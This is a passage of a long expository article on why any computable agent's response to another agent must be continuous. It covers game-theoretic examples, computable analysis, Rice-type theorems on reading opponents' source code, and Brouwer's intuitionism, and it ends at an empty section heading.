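# What a Computable Agent Cannot Do in Response to Other Agents: The Continuity Constraint

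## What does it mean for an agent to respond to another agent?

The continuity constraint is a limit on what a computer program can do in response to other agents. A program reads only a finite part of its input before it acts. If the input is infinite, or arrives only as a series of approximations, the program's action cannot depend on an exact value that no finite part of the input determines. In mathematical terms, the function from input to action is continuous, which loosely means it has no jumps. The subject draws on game theory, which studies decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, and on computable analysis, which extends the theory of computation to real numbers and other infinite objects.

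Suppose a designer instructs an agent to cooperate exactly when the other agent cooperates with probability at least 0.9. The agent's program must then compare the other agent's probability of cooperating with 0.9. Whether it can do this depends on the form in which it receives that probability.

### Two games

The word "cooperate" comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff for the player who picks the column.

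| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2006) call a game a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the exact payoffs, if a lone defector earns the most, followed by players who both cooperate, players who both defect and, last, a lone cooperator. With the payoffs above, if the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so defecting earns 1 more on average for any *p*.

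Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows heads or tails; the row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A predictable player loses this game, so it is better to randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions, and a *best response* is a strategy that gives the highest expected payoff against what the others do. If the column player shows heads with probability *p*, the row player's expected payoff is 2*p* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*p* from tails. Heads is therefore the best response when *p* is above 1/2, and tails when it is below. At exactly 1/2, heads, tails and every mixture of them are equally good. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. Matching pennies and the Prisoner's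 Dilemma each have only one. In matching pennies both players show heads half the time, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect.

Designers have a reason to build agents that cooperate conditionally when they submit programs instead of moves, because this changes the game. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) defines a program version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program, each program receives the other as input, and the two outputs determine the payoffs. In this game, a program that cooperates only with cooperators gives the other designer a reason to submit a cooperator.

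The designer chooses a *policy*, a function from what the agent observes to its action, or to the probability of each action. With two possible actions, a single number between 0 and 1 can describe the output, and *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* sets up its agents this way. An agent responds to another agent when it follows a policy whose input carries information about the other agent.

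### What the agent receives

The input may be the other agent's source code, a finite text. The simplest program that uses it is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. But CliqueBot compares only the text of the programs, so it would defect against a copy of itself with one variable renamed, even though the copy would still compute the same function.

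A response is *behaviour-based*, or extensional, if it depends only on what the other program does and not on how its author wrote it. Unlike CliqueBot's response, that of the εGroundedFairBot, also described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), is behaviour-based. With a small probability ε this program cooperates unconditionally; otherwise it simulates the opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. Without the ε, two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other forever. The 0.9 instruction is also behaviour-based, at least as its designer stated it, since it refers only to the other agent's probability of cooperating.

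An agent may also be unable to see the other agent's code and see only its behaviour, either as a stream of moves or as answers to questions about what it would do in particular situations. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, contrast this with program games, where a program has to work out from its opponent's code whether the opponent ever cooperates. In their model, two agents watch a simulation of their encounter before they act. The simulated agents have first watched a simulation of their own, and so on, with a small chance (1%, say) at each level that the device does not run another. Every agent in the chain sees a list of past moves and none of the code, so nothing like CliqueBot is possible.

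A stream of moves is a poor source of information for the 0.9 instruction. Even if the other agent's moves are independent and always have the same probability, its rate of cooperation over 1,000 moves will typically miss the true probability by about one percentage point. No finite record strictly rules out any probability between 0 and 1, though it can make some of them very unlikely.

The third possibility is that the agent receives increasingly accurate approximations to the other's probabilities or payoffs, each with a guaranteed margin of error. Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, treat payoffs this way and remark that this fits the idea of a physical quantity measured repeatedly with increasing expected accuracy. The number can also describe something else, such as how different the two agents' policies are. In *Similarity-based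 cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two agents see only a noisy measure of this difference, and each cooperates if the measure is at most its own threshold. For example, if the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, and the measure is the gap between them, 1/4, plus random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, then the first agent cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

Source code is at least as informative as approximations. Suppose the other program tosses coins and, with probability 1, eventually decides. An agent with the code can run it on all possible sequences of tosses in parallel, keeping one total for the probability of the sequences that have led to cooperation so far and another for those that have led to defection. Once the probability of the remaining sequences is below one in a thousand, the cooperation total is within one in a thousand of the true probability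 of cooperation. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, state the general principle that a program for an infinite object provides at least as much information as the object itself written out on an infinite tape, and for some tasks provides more.

### Names for real numbers

Most real numbers have no finite description, because there are uncountably many reals and only countably many finite texts. However, an infinite sequence of symbols can describe any real number. *Computable Analysis with Applications to Dynamic Systems* (Collins, 2010) describes how an ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can work with such sequences. The machine runs forever, reading symbols from an input tape and writing symbols to an output tape, and it may never change a symbol it has written. At every moment, it has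 read and written only finitely many symbols.

A *name* of an object is an infinite sequence that describes it. A *represented space* is a pair (*X*, δ), where *X* is a set of objects and δ is a function from some of the infinite sequences onto *X* that takes each name to the object it names. Some sequences may name nothing, but every object has at least one name, and usually many. A program computes a function *f* on the space if, given any name of *x*, it writes a name of *f*(*x*). The program's function from names to names is called a *realizer* of *f*.

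Decimal expansions are familiar names for real numbers, but they are a bad choice for computation. Suppose a program has to multiply its input by 3, and the input begins 0.333. If the program starts its output with "1.", the next input digit may be a 0, which makes the product less than 1. If it starts with "0.", the next input digit may be a 7, which makes the product greater than 1. So the program has to keep reading, and if the threes never stop, it never writes anything. Either beginning would have been right on this input, because 0.999… and 1.000… are the same number. According to Escardó (2000), in *Introduction to exact numerical computation*, Brouwer discovered in 1920 that decimals are unsuitable for exact computation. *Rethinking real numbers as infinite decimals* (2021) proves that neither addition nor multiplication is computable on decimals in their usual encoding.

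Multiplication by 3 becomes computable if we name a real number *x* by a sequence of fractions *q*₀, *q*₁, *q*₂, … in which each *q*ₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of *x*. A program reads *q*ₙ₊₂ and writes 3*q*ₙ₊₂ as its *n*-th approximation. The error is at most 3 × 2⁻ⁿ⁻², which is three quarters of the permitted 2⁻ⁿ. Pauly notes in *Computation with Real Numbers* that addition, division, sines and exponentials also become computable.

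Without the guaranteed rate, a sequence could stay at 0.5 for its first million terms and then converge to 0.9, and no finite part of it would give any information about the limit. Other notations work equally well. One, which Cauchy proposed in 1840, keeps the digits but also allows negative ones, so a program that has written "1." too early can correct itself with a −1 in the next place. Escardó lists seven such systems, and programs can translate between any two of them.

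### Open sets and continuity

Two infinite sequences are close if they agree on a long initial stretch, or *prefix*. A set of names is *open* if every name in it has a finite prefix such that all names with that prefix are also in the set. An open set therefore corresponds to a property that a reader can confirm, whenever it holds, by reading a finite part of the name. If the property does not hold, the reader may wait forever.

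The property "the other agent cooperates with probability greater than 0.9" is open. If the true value is 0.91, the agent eventually reads an approximation whose error range lies entirely above 0.9, and no later term can overturn this. The property "at least 0.9" is not open, because the number 0.9 has the name 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, …, and any finite number of these terms could also begin a name of a number slightly below 0.9.

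A function on sequences is *continuous* if every finite part of the output depends on only a finite part of the input. More exactly, for each input and each *n* there is a *k* such that every input with the same first *k* symbols leads to an output with the same first *n* symbols. If the output is a single action, this means that some finite prefix of each input determines the action. For functions on real numbers, continuity has its more familiar meaning, that any desired accuracy in the output can be achieved by making the input accurate enough.

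Brattka, Gherardi and Pauly (2017), in *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis*, warn against confusing continuity of functions on names with continuity of functions on the objects those names refer to. For real numbers with the names described above, the two notions coincide.

The 0.9 instruction is not continuous. It sends every probability below 0.9 to "defect" and 0.9 itself to "cooperate", so when the probability is exactly 0.9, no approximation of it, however accurate, determines the output. Collins discusses the same function as the step that engineers use to model a switch, and observes that the computation fails only at the step. Since every computable function on names is continuous, an agent that receives approximations cannot follow the instruction on every input.

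A computable agent can follow a smoothed version of a threshold rule. The agent defects when the other's probability of cooperating is below 0.89 and cooperates when it is above 0.91. In between, its own probability of cooperating rises linearly from 0 to 1. The slope there is 50, so an error in the input grows at most fiftyfold in the output. Reading six more terms of the input's name compensates for this, because each further term halves the error bound and 2⁶ = 64 is greater than 50.

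### When several answers are correct

Smoothing requires the agent to randomise. A designer who wants a definite action can instead relax the instruction so that the agent cooperates if the other's probability is at least 0.9, defects if it is at most 0.8, and may do either in between. This is a *multivalued problem*, a task with several correct answers for some inputs. A program solves it if, for every name of every admissible input, it produces one of the correct answers.

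Here a single approximation is enough. The agent reads *q*₅, which is within 1/32 of the true probability, and cooperates if *q*₅ is above 0.85. If the true probability is at least 0.9, *q*₅ is above 0.868, and if it is at most 0.8, *q*₅ is below 0.832, so the agent acts correctly in both cases.

At a true probability of exactly 0.85, however, the outcome depends on the name. If *q*₅ happens to be 0.86, the agent cooperates, and if it is 0.84, the agent defects, although the other agent is the same in both cases. The program's solution is therefore not behaviour-based, even though the task refers only to behaviour. The agent gets a definite action by letting the arbitrary choice of name decide some cases.

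Many questions in game theory have more than one correct answer. In matching pennies, every strategy is a best response to an opponent who shows heads exactly half the time. Many games have several Nash equilibria, so Crook and Pauly treat the search for one as a multivalued problem, in which an algorithm may find different equilibria when given different names of the same game.

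## Why is every computable response continuous?

A program reads only a finite part of its input before it acts, so it would act the same way on any other input that begins with that part. This is the finite-use principle, and it gives a short proof that computable functions are continuous.

### The proof

Collins proves the theorem by counting steps. Suppose a program, given the input *p*, has written the first *n* symbols of its output after *m* steps. It reads at most one symbol per step, so it has read at most the first *m* symbols of *p*. If another input *q* has the same first *m* symbols, the program goes through the same *m* steps and writes the same *n* symbols, because it is deterministic. Such an *m* exists for every *n*, which is what continuity means for functions on sequences.

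The proof does not depend on the details of Turing machines. Schröder (2020), in *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces*, replaces the machine with a function from finite inputs to finite outputs. Extending the input can add symbols to the end of the output but cannot change or remove any. If the output for an infinite input begins with *w*, then some finite prefix *u* of that input is enough to produce *w*, so the output for every input that begins with *u* also begins with *w*.

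The theorem so far is about names, but an agent's designer cares about the number a name represents. Let *x* be the other agent's probability of cooperating, and choose a name of *x* that is twice as accurate as required, so that each *q*ₙ is within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ of *x*. Suppose the agent acts after reading *q*₀, …, *q*_N, and let *y* be any number within 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾ of *x*. Then the distance from *q*ₙ to *y* is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾ ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for every *n* up to *N*. The terms the agent has read therefore also begin a name of *y*, and given that name the agent takes the same action. If its action depends only on the number and not on the name, it takes that action for every number within 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾ of *x*.

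The 0.9 instruction fails this condition. Suppose the agent reads the name 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, … and correctly cooperates after the ten terms *q*₀ to *q*₉. Because the last term has an error bound of 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195, the same ten terms also begin a name of 0.8985, so the agent cooperates with an opponent against which it should defect. If it read a thousand terms first, there would still be a counterexample, but closer to 0.9. If the designer changes "at least 0.9" to "more than 0.9", the agent has to defect at exactly 0.9, and it then also defects against some opponents slightly above 0.9, with which it should cooperate.

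An agent can avoid ever making an error, but then it must keep reading forever when the number is exactly 0.9. For such cases, Collins describes an output type with the values true, false and indeterminate. The program writes zeros while it is undecided, then a 1, then one more digit for its answer. *Continuous and monotone machines* also adds an undecided value to handle the sign function, which separates positive from negative numbers.

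 In a game, an output of endless zeros means that the agent never moves.

### Only constant answers

If a deterministic agent halts on every name of every number in [0,1] and gives one answer per number, then it gives the same answer for all of them, because it treats neighbouring numbers alike and the interval has no gaps.

To see why, suppose that the agent defects at 0 and cooperates at 1 (any two numbers with different answers would do). If it cooperates at 1/2, keep the interval from 0 to 1/2, and if it defects there, keep the interval from 1/2 to 1. Either way, the agent defects at the left end of the remaining interval and cooperates at the right end. Keep halving the interval by the same rule. After *k* halvings it has length 2⁻ᵏ, so the intervals close in on a single number *x*. The agent does the same thing at every number within some distance *d* of *x*. Once 2⁻ᵏ is smaller than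 *d*, both ends of the interval lie within that distance, so the agent must do the same thing at both, which contradicts its defecting at one end and cooperating at the other.

*Continuous and monotone machines* (2020) gives the reason in topological terms. A continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets, and the real numbers are connected while a set of separate answers is not.

The corollary excludes every deterministic rule that depends on the probability, including "cooperate if the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7". Observing several probabilities at once does not help, because a straight line connects any two lists of probabilities and the bisection works along that line. Such a rule can be computable if the possible inputs have a gap. For example, if the designer knows that the other agent never cooperates with a probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent can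 read *q*₄, which is within 1/16 of the true probability, and cooperate if it is above 0.5.

### Why a stronger computer does not help

An *oracle* is an imagined device that answers questions a program may not be able to answer itself, such as whether a given program ever halts. Ziegler, in *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity*, observes that the continuity theorem still holds for machines with any fixed oracle. Before it acts, the program can ask the oracle only finitely many questions, and these depend only on the part of the input it has read. On another input with the same prefix, it asks the same questions and gets the same answers, so the oracle gives it no information about the unread part of the input.

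Conversely, every continuous function defined on all infinite sequences is computable with some oracle, so continuity is the only restriction on such functions when any oracle is allowed. The oracle can store every pair (*v*, *w*) of finite strings such that all inputs beginning with *v* lead to outputs beginning with *w*, because there are only countably many such pairs. The program reads its input, looks up the pairs that match what it has read so far, and writes the corresponding outputs. Continuity guarantees that the list contains a suitable pair for every symbol of the output. Ziegler contrasts this with functions on finite strings, every one of which is computable with a suitable oracle.

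*A Generalization of Markov's Approach to the Continuity Problem* (Rauzy, 2023) states the same equivalence for functions on the real numbers and notes that it fails when the input is a program that computes the number. For tasks with several correct answers, *Relative Computability and Uniform Continuity of Relations* (2011) likewise states that some oracle makes the task solvable if and only if a continuous function maps each name of the input to a name of a correct answer.

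An agent can follow the 0.9 instruction if it is allowed to revise its output, writing a sequence of numbers that converges to its probability of cooperating but has no error bounds. It writes 1 until an approximation shows that the other agent's probability is below 0.9, and 0 from then on. This is of little use to an agent that has to move, because if the other's probability is exactly 0.9, the agent never knows that its current output is final.

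If the input also lacks error bounds, even this method fails. Brattka and Hertling proved this, and Ziegler reports that their proof came as a surprise. In the proof, we first feed the agent the number 0.8 over and over. Its outputs must converge to 0, so it eventually writes a number below 1/3. We then switch to 0.85 until it writes another number below 1/3, then to 0.875, and so on, halving the distance to 0.9 each time. The inputs converge to 0.9, so the outputs should converge to 1, but infinitely many are below 1/3.

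### Why coin flips do not help

A randomised agent could cooperate with different probabilities against different opponents, so the constancy corollary does not apply to it, but its response must still be continuous. Let *c*(*x*) and *d*(*x*) be the probabilities that the agent cooperates and defects when its opponent cooperates with probability *x*. Both depend only on *x*, and the agent halts with probability 1.

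Suppose *c*(*x*) is greater than *t*. Each run that ends in cooperation uses only finitely many coin tosses, so some finite collection of these runs has total probability above *t*. These runs read only a finite prefix of the name of *x*, so the agent cooperates with probability above *t* on every name with that prefix. If we again start from a name that is twice as accurate as necessary, every number close enough to *x* has such a name. So *c* cannot suddenly drop as we move away from *x*. This property is called *lower semicontinuity*. Ziegler proves a general version of this step for any function whose values a machine approximates only from below, with or without an oracle.

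The same argument shows that *d* cannot drop suddenly. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, *c* cannot rise suddenly either, so both probabilities are continuous.

If the agent is allowed not to halt, its response can jump, but at the jump it must have some chance of not halting. Suppose it cooperates with probability 0.2 just below the threshold and 0.7 just above it, and halts with probability 1 on both sides. At the threshold, lower semicontinuity means it cooperates with probability at most 0.2 and defects with probability at most 0.3. So it fails to halt there with probability at least 0.5, which is the size of the jump.

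Ziegler does find that a nondeterministic machine, which is allowed to guess, can compute a step function. *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) relates this to Las Vegas computation, in which a program makes random guesses and must detect a bad guess in finite time. The two notions coincide if the guesses may succeed with any probability. Such a program can guess that the number is at least 0.9, begin its output, and report a failure if a later approximation refutes the guess. This method does not work for an agent that cannot take its move back once it has cooperated.

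### Ramps and overlapping tests

A randomised agent can still follow a smoothed threshold rule, or ramp. For a threshold of one half, the ramp can run from 0.49 to 0.51. If the other agent cooperates with probability *x* in that range, the randomised agent cooperates with probability 50(*x* − 0.49).

A simple way to build this agent is to randomise the threshold. The agent tosses coins to generate the binary digits of a random number *T*, spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. It cooperates if *x* is above *T* and defects if *x* is below. It would read forever if *x* were exactly equal to *T*, but this has probability 0. With enough coin tosses to fix *T* almost exactly, the chance that the agent is still undecided after reading *q*₁₅ is below 1%, and each further term roughly halves it. The designer can make the ramp as narrow as desired, but each halving of its width requires the agent to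 read about one more term.

A deterministic agent can use an overlapping test instead. It searches in parallel for proof that *x* is below 0.51 and proof that *x* is above 0.49. It stops at the first proof it finds, defecting if that proof shows *x* is below 0.51 and cooperating if it shows *x* is above 0.49. If it finds both at once, it defects. Every number satisfies at least one of the two conditions, and the agent always decides by the time it has read *q*₇, because an error range of width 2 × 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0156, cannot contain both 0.49 and 0.51.

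Between 0.49 and 0.51 both conditions hold, and the name can decide which proof comes first, as it could decide the action under the relaxed version of the 0.9 instruction. Any correct program has to defect at 0.4 and cooperate at 0.6, so by the constancy corollary it cannot both always halt and always give the same answer for the same number. If it always halts, it treats some opponent between 0.49 and 0.51 in two different ways. Two copies of the same agent can then act differently against the same opponent, because each has measured it separately.

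### Brouwer's continuity principle

L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism, arrived at similar theorems before Turing machines existed. Intuitionism holds that mathematics is a creation of the mind and that a statement is true only once someone has proved it. By that standard, even Brouwer's own fixed-point theorem holds only in an approximate form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008).

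Brouwer's real numbers include ones that arise from *choice sequences*, infinite sequences whose terms someone chooses one after another, more or less freely. Such a sequence is never complete. The continuity principle requires that if a method assigns a whole number to every choice sequence, each number depends only on some finite initial part of its sequence. *Arguments for the continuity principle* (van Atten and van Dalen, 2002) traces the idea to a note Brouwer wrote in the margin of his lecture notes in the autumn of 1916.

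Brouwer first used the principle to show that no one can give every choice sequence a different number. A sequence's number would depend only on, say, its first 20 terms, so every other sequence that starts with those 20 terms would have the same number.

Brouwer (1927), in *Über Definitionsbereiche von Funktionen*, proved the main theorem about functions, which is that every function defined on the whole interval [0,1] is *uniformly continuous*. This means that for any desired accuracy of the output, a single accuracy of the input suffices everywhere on the interval. The continuity principle alone gives a sufficient prefix for each sequence, but the necessary length could vary without limit from one sequence to another. As Oosting (2016) explains in *On "pseudofull" subsets of the continuum*, Brouwer used the bar theorem and the fan theorem to bound this length. The fan theorem applies to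 sequences with only finitely many options at each step. If every such sequence has a sufficient prefix, then one prefix length is enough for all of them.

It also follows that the continuum is *indecomposable*, which means that no one can divide it into two non-empty parts so that every real number belongs to one or the other. Such a division would give a function equal to 0 on one part and 1 on the other, but a continuous function with only these two values is constant. This result is the intuitionistic counterpart of the corollary about agents that always halt.

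The grounds are different, however, because a machine has not yet read the rest of its input, whereas the rest of a choice sequence does not yet exist. The computability proof belongs to ordinary mathematics, where the step function at 0.9 exists but no machine can compute it. For Brouwer, no such function on the whole continuum exists, so intuitionism contradicts ordinary mathematics here instead of merely restricting it. In his 1951 Cambridge lectures, published as *Lectures on Intuitionism* (1981), Brouwer attributed such theorems to the way mathematical objects develop from the basic intuition of time.

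The continuity principle is also not a claim about computable sequences. Van Atten and van Dalen note that it is incompatible with Church's thesis, which in this setting means that each sequence has a program that generates it. If that were true, one could assign to each sequence the number of such a program. By the continuity principle, this number would depend only on a prefix of the sequence, so a single program would have to generate all the different sequences with that prefix, which is impossible.

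Van Atten and van Dalen also point out that Brouwer gave little or no argument for the principle. They find it obvious for *lawless* sequences, where only the terms chosen so far are ever available. It is less obvious for a sequence that follows a known rule, because the rule is a finite text that contains information about all the later terms.

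## Does reading the other agent's source code help?

The proof that every computable response is continuous relies on the agent acting before it has read all of its input. Source code seems to avoid this problem because it is finite, so the agent can read all of it, and it determines everything the other program will ever do.

For behaviour-based agents, this advantage almost disappears. The code determines the other agent's behaviour, but in general an agent has to run the code to learn that behaviour, and in finite time it sees only a finite part of it.

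### A program that waits for the verdict

Suppose each opponent is a program that plays C or D in rounds 0, 1, 2, and so on forever. Agent A reads the opponent's code and then makes a single choice. Its designer wants it to cooperate with exactly those programs that always play C.

To defeat A, we write a program P that, in round *t*, runs A on P's own code for *t* steps. If A halts within those steps and cooperates, P plays D. Otherwise P plays C. Each round takes finite time, so P always makes a move.

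If A cooperates with P after, say, 5,000 steps, P plays D from round 5,000 on, and A should have defected. If A defects, P plays C forever, and A should have cooperated. If A never halts, P also plays C forever, and A never makes its move. A fails however it analyses the code, whether it simulates P, searches for proofs about P, or looks for places where P runs A.

P can use its own code without circularity because of Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. Informally, the theorem says that a program can have access to its own description (Keller, 2010, *The Recursion Theorem*). The proof takes one line in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) and needs only a way to fix one of a program's inputs in advance. Let S(*a*, *b*) be the text of the program made from program *a* by fixing its first input as the text *b*. Let E be a program that takes a text *x* and a round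 *t*, computes the text S(*x*, *x*), and follows the rule above with that text in place of "the code of P". Let P be S(E, E). Running P in round *t* means running E on the inputs E and *t*, so E computes S(E, E), which is the code of P.

The same construction defeats an agent A that tries to follow the 0.9 instruction by reading code. This time the program writes approximations to a number. Its *n*-th approximation is 0.9, unless A has halted on the program's own code within *n* steps and cooperated. If A did so after *k* steps, the program writes 0.9 − 2⁻ᵏ instead. The earlier approximations are still accurate enough, because they differ from the new number by only 2⁻ᵏ. An opponent can cooperate with probability exactly equal to this number by comparing it with a random one. That probability is slightly below 0.9 if A cooperates and exactly 0.9 otherwise.

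### Opponents that may never answer

To state the general results, we treat a program's behaviour as a function from whole numbers to answers. The number may stand for a round, or for the text of a program that the opponent must play against. The function is *total* if the program gives an answer for every number, and *partial* if the program may run forever on some of them. A property of behaviours is *decidable* from code if some agent, given a program's code, always halts and correctly reports whether the program has the property. It is *semidecidable* if some agent halts exactly on the programs that have it.

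By Rice's theorem (1953), a property of partial computable functions is decidable from code only if all of these functions have it or none do. To prove this, suppose a behaviour-based agent halts on every program, cooperates with G and defects against H. By the recursion theorem, there is a program P that runs the agent on P's own code, then behaves like H if the agent cooperates and like G if the agent defects. Either way, the agent treats P differently from a program with the same behaviour, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is behaviour-based.

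A deterministic, behaviour-based agent that halts against every possible program must do the same thing against all of them. The εGroundedFairBot avoids this because it can run forever when the opponent it simulates does. The same limit applies to an agent that only observes behaviour and can't read code. Against a program that never answers, it would have to act without having seen anything, and any other program might look the same up to that moment.

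By the Rice–Shapiro theorem (1956), if a property of partial computable functions is semidecidable from code, then a function *f* has it exactly when some finite part of *f* has it. A finite part agrees with *f* on finitely many inputs and is undefined on all others. "Plays C in rounds 0 to 9" is semidecidable, but "never plays D" is not. A program that never outputs anything never plays D, so if this property were semidecidable, every function would have it, including those that play D.

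An observer can confirm any property that the Rice–Shapiro theorem allows, but may have to ask several questions in parallel. Moschovakis gives the example of a program that answers at least one of two questions, 0 and 1. An observer that waits for an answer to question 0 before asking question 1 may wait forever, even though the program would have answered question 1.

### Opponents that always answer

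If the designer knows that every opponent answers every question, Rice's theorem no longer applies. For instance, an agent can cooperate with the programs that play C in round 0 and defect against the rest. The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem applies instead.

The theorem applies if the agent halts with a verdict on every program that computes a total function and gives the same verdict on any two such programs that compute the same function. The agent may do anything on other programs. In that case, for every total program F there is a number *k*, computable from the code of F, such that the agent gives the same verdict on every total program that agrees with F on questions 0 to *k* − 1. This means the agent's response is continuous, and a machine could produce the same response by questioning the opponent without seeing its code.

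The proof uses self-referential programs twice. Suppose the agent cooperates with F. The argument for defection is the same.

We first show that the agent also cooperates with a program that agrees with F for as many rounds as we like and eventually plays only C. The program copies F for at least the required number of rounds, continues until it detects that the agent cooperates with the program's own code, and then plays C forever. If the agent never cooperated with this program, the program would copy F forever, and a behaviour-based agent would have to cooperate with it. So the agent does cooperate, and the program does switch to C. We call a behaviour *settled* if it is C from some round on.

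We can then write a program Q that copies F until it sees the agent cooperate with Q, after *k* steps. Q then searches for a settled behaviour that agrees with F in rounds 0 to *k* − 1 but that the agent defects against. If Q finds one, it copies that behaviour from then on. The agent must cooperate with Q at some point, since otherwise Q would copy F forever.

Now suppose that the agent defects against some total program G that agrees with F in the first *k* rounds. By the first step, it also defects against a settled behaviour that agrees with G in those rounds, so Q's search succeeds. Q then behaves exactly as the settled behaviour it found, but the agent cooperates with Q and defects against that settled behaviour. This is a contradiction, so there is no such G. To find *k*, we run the agent on Q and count the steps.

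Tseitin's version covers many metric spaces, including the real numbers, so it also applies to randomised agents. If an agent halts with probability 1, we can compute its probability of cooperating to any accuracy from the opponent's code. If this probability depends only on the opponent's behaviour, it must be a continuous function of that behaviour.

*Computability of simple games* (2007) applies the theorem to coalitions of infinitely many players. An algorithm receives a program that computes whether any given player belongs to the coalition, and must decide whether the coalition wins. The theorem implies that this decision can depend on the membership of only finitely many players.

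*Spreen spaces and the synthetic Kreisel-Lacombe-Shoenfield-Tseitin theorem* (Bauer, 2023) gives the theorem a form closer to Brouwer's continuity principle. Bauer works in constructive mathematics, without referring to programs, and proves that every function from a broad class of spaces to *regular* spaces, which include metric spaces, is continuous. The proof is very short. It is harder to show that the class contains interesting spaces, and Bauer adds axioms about computability to show this.

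Unlike the continuity theorem for names, the theorem for code fails if the agent has a halting oracle, as Rauzy notes. The agent can ask the oracle whether a search for the opponent's first D would ever end, and cooperate if the answer is no. This works only if opponents cannot use the oracle, because otherwise they can again run the agent on their own code and do the opposite of what it predicts.

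### Friedberg's example

Hoyrup and Rojas compare what an agent can find out from code with what it can find out from behaviour alone:

| Opponent's behaviour | Decidable properties | Semidecidable properties |
|---|---|---|
| Partial function | Code reveals no more (Rice, 1953) | Code reveals no more (Rice–Shapiro, 1956) |
| Total function | Code reveals no more (Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield, 1957; Tseitin, 1962) | Code can reveal more (Friedberg, 1958) |

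Friedberg's example is easiest to explain in terms of program length. A number *n* is *compressible* if some program shorter than log₂ *n* bits outputs it. Infinitely many numbers are incompressible, because there are too few short programs to output every number. The example is the property that an opponent either always plays C or plays its first D in a round whose number is compressible. This property depends only on the opponent's behaviour.

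An agent with the opponent's code can semidecide whether the opponent either always plays C or first plays D in a compressible round, meaning a round *n* that some program shorter than log₂ *n* bits outputs. Suppose the opponent's program, together with a few fixed instructions for reporting the round of its first D, is 30 bits long. (Real programs are much longer, but the argument is the same.) The agent runs the opponent up to round 2³⁰, about a billion. If the opponent has played only C, the agent can safely cooperate, because either the opponent always plays C or its first D comes in a later round *n*. In the second case, *n* is compressible because a 30-bit program outputs it and log₂ *n* is more than 30. If the agent does see a first D by round 2³⁰, in round *n*, it searches for a program shorter than log₂ *n* bits that outputs *n*, and cooperates if it finds one.

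An agent that only observes behaviour can never safely cooperate with an opponent that always plays C. However many rounds it watches, it cannot rule out a first D in a later, incompressible round.

*Topological analysis of representations* (Hoyrup, 2018) gives an example that uses numbered programs instead of program lengths. Number all programs 0, 1, 2, …, and let program 0 always play C. An opponent has the property if, for every *n*, at least one of the programs 0 to *n* makes the same moves as the opponent in rounds 0 to *n*. If the opponent is program 700, the condition holds automatically from *n* = 700 on, because program 700 matches itself, so the agent has to check only the first 700 values of *n*. Without the code, the agent could never stop checking, because later moves could still break the condition. After 1,000 rounds of C, there are 2,048 possible sequences for the next 11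 rounds, and the programs 0 to 1,010 can match at most 1,011 of them, so the opponent could still play a sequence that none of them matches.

Neither property is decidable from code. In Friedberg's example, if the first D comes early and in an incompressible round, the agent searches forever for a short program that does not exist. So any agent that uses this extra information will wait forever against some opponents.

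### What a bound on program length is worth

Friedberg's agent uses the opponent's code only by running it and using its length. Hoyrup and Rojas proved that there is nothing else in the code to exploit. A property of total computable functions is semidecidable from code if and only if it is semidecidable from the behaviour together with any upper bound on the behaviour's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The same equivalence holds for computable functions between a wide range of spaces.

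According to Rauzy, Borel had a similar idea in 1912. He suggested that approximations alone cannot identify a number, but the size of its definition might help. A bound on that size is not enough to compute a discontinuous function on the real numbers, but it does make some additional properties semidecidable.

The proof of the equivalence also shows how an agent can use such a bound. Suppose a machine M reads code and halts exactly on the programs with some property of their behavior, and that a program that always plays C has this property. For any program G, let P be a program that runs M on P's own code, one step per round, playing C until M halts and then copying G. M must halt on P, because otherwise P would always play C and so have the property. If M halts after *n* steps and G plays C in the first *n* rounds, then P behaves exactly like G, so G has the property too.

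An agent that cannot see the code may still know that some program of at most *k* bits produces the opponent's behaviour. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs that short, so the agent can compute *n* for each and take the largest value. If the opponent plays C for that many rounds, the agent can be certain that the opponent has the property.

The agent can also use the bound to predict the opponent's moves. It starts with a list of all programs of at most *k* bits and crosses out each one it finds disagreeing with the opponent. To predict the next move, it runs the remaining programs in parallel and takes the first answer. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least one program, so the agent makes fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ mistakes. But it may never know whether it will make another. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that no algorithm can in general compute a correct program from the opponent's behaviour and a bound,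 even if the list contains only two candidates.

They also found that the equivalence can fail when the opponent's behaviour is a partial function and the reader's output is a more complicated kind of infinite object than a sequence or a real number. They left open the corresponding question for total functions.

### Weaker opponents and limited time

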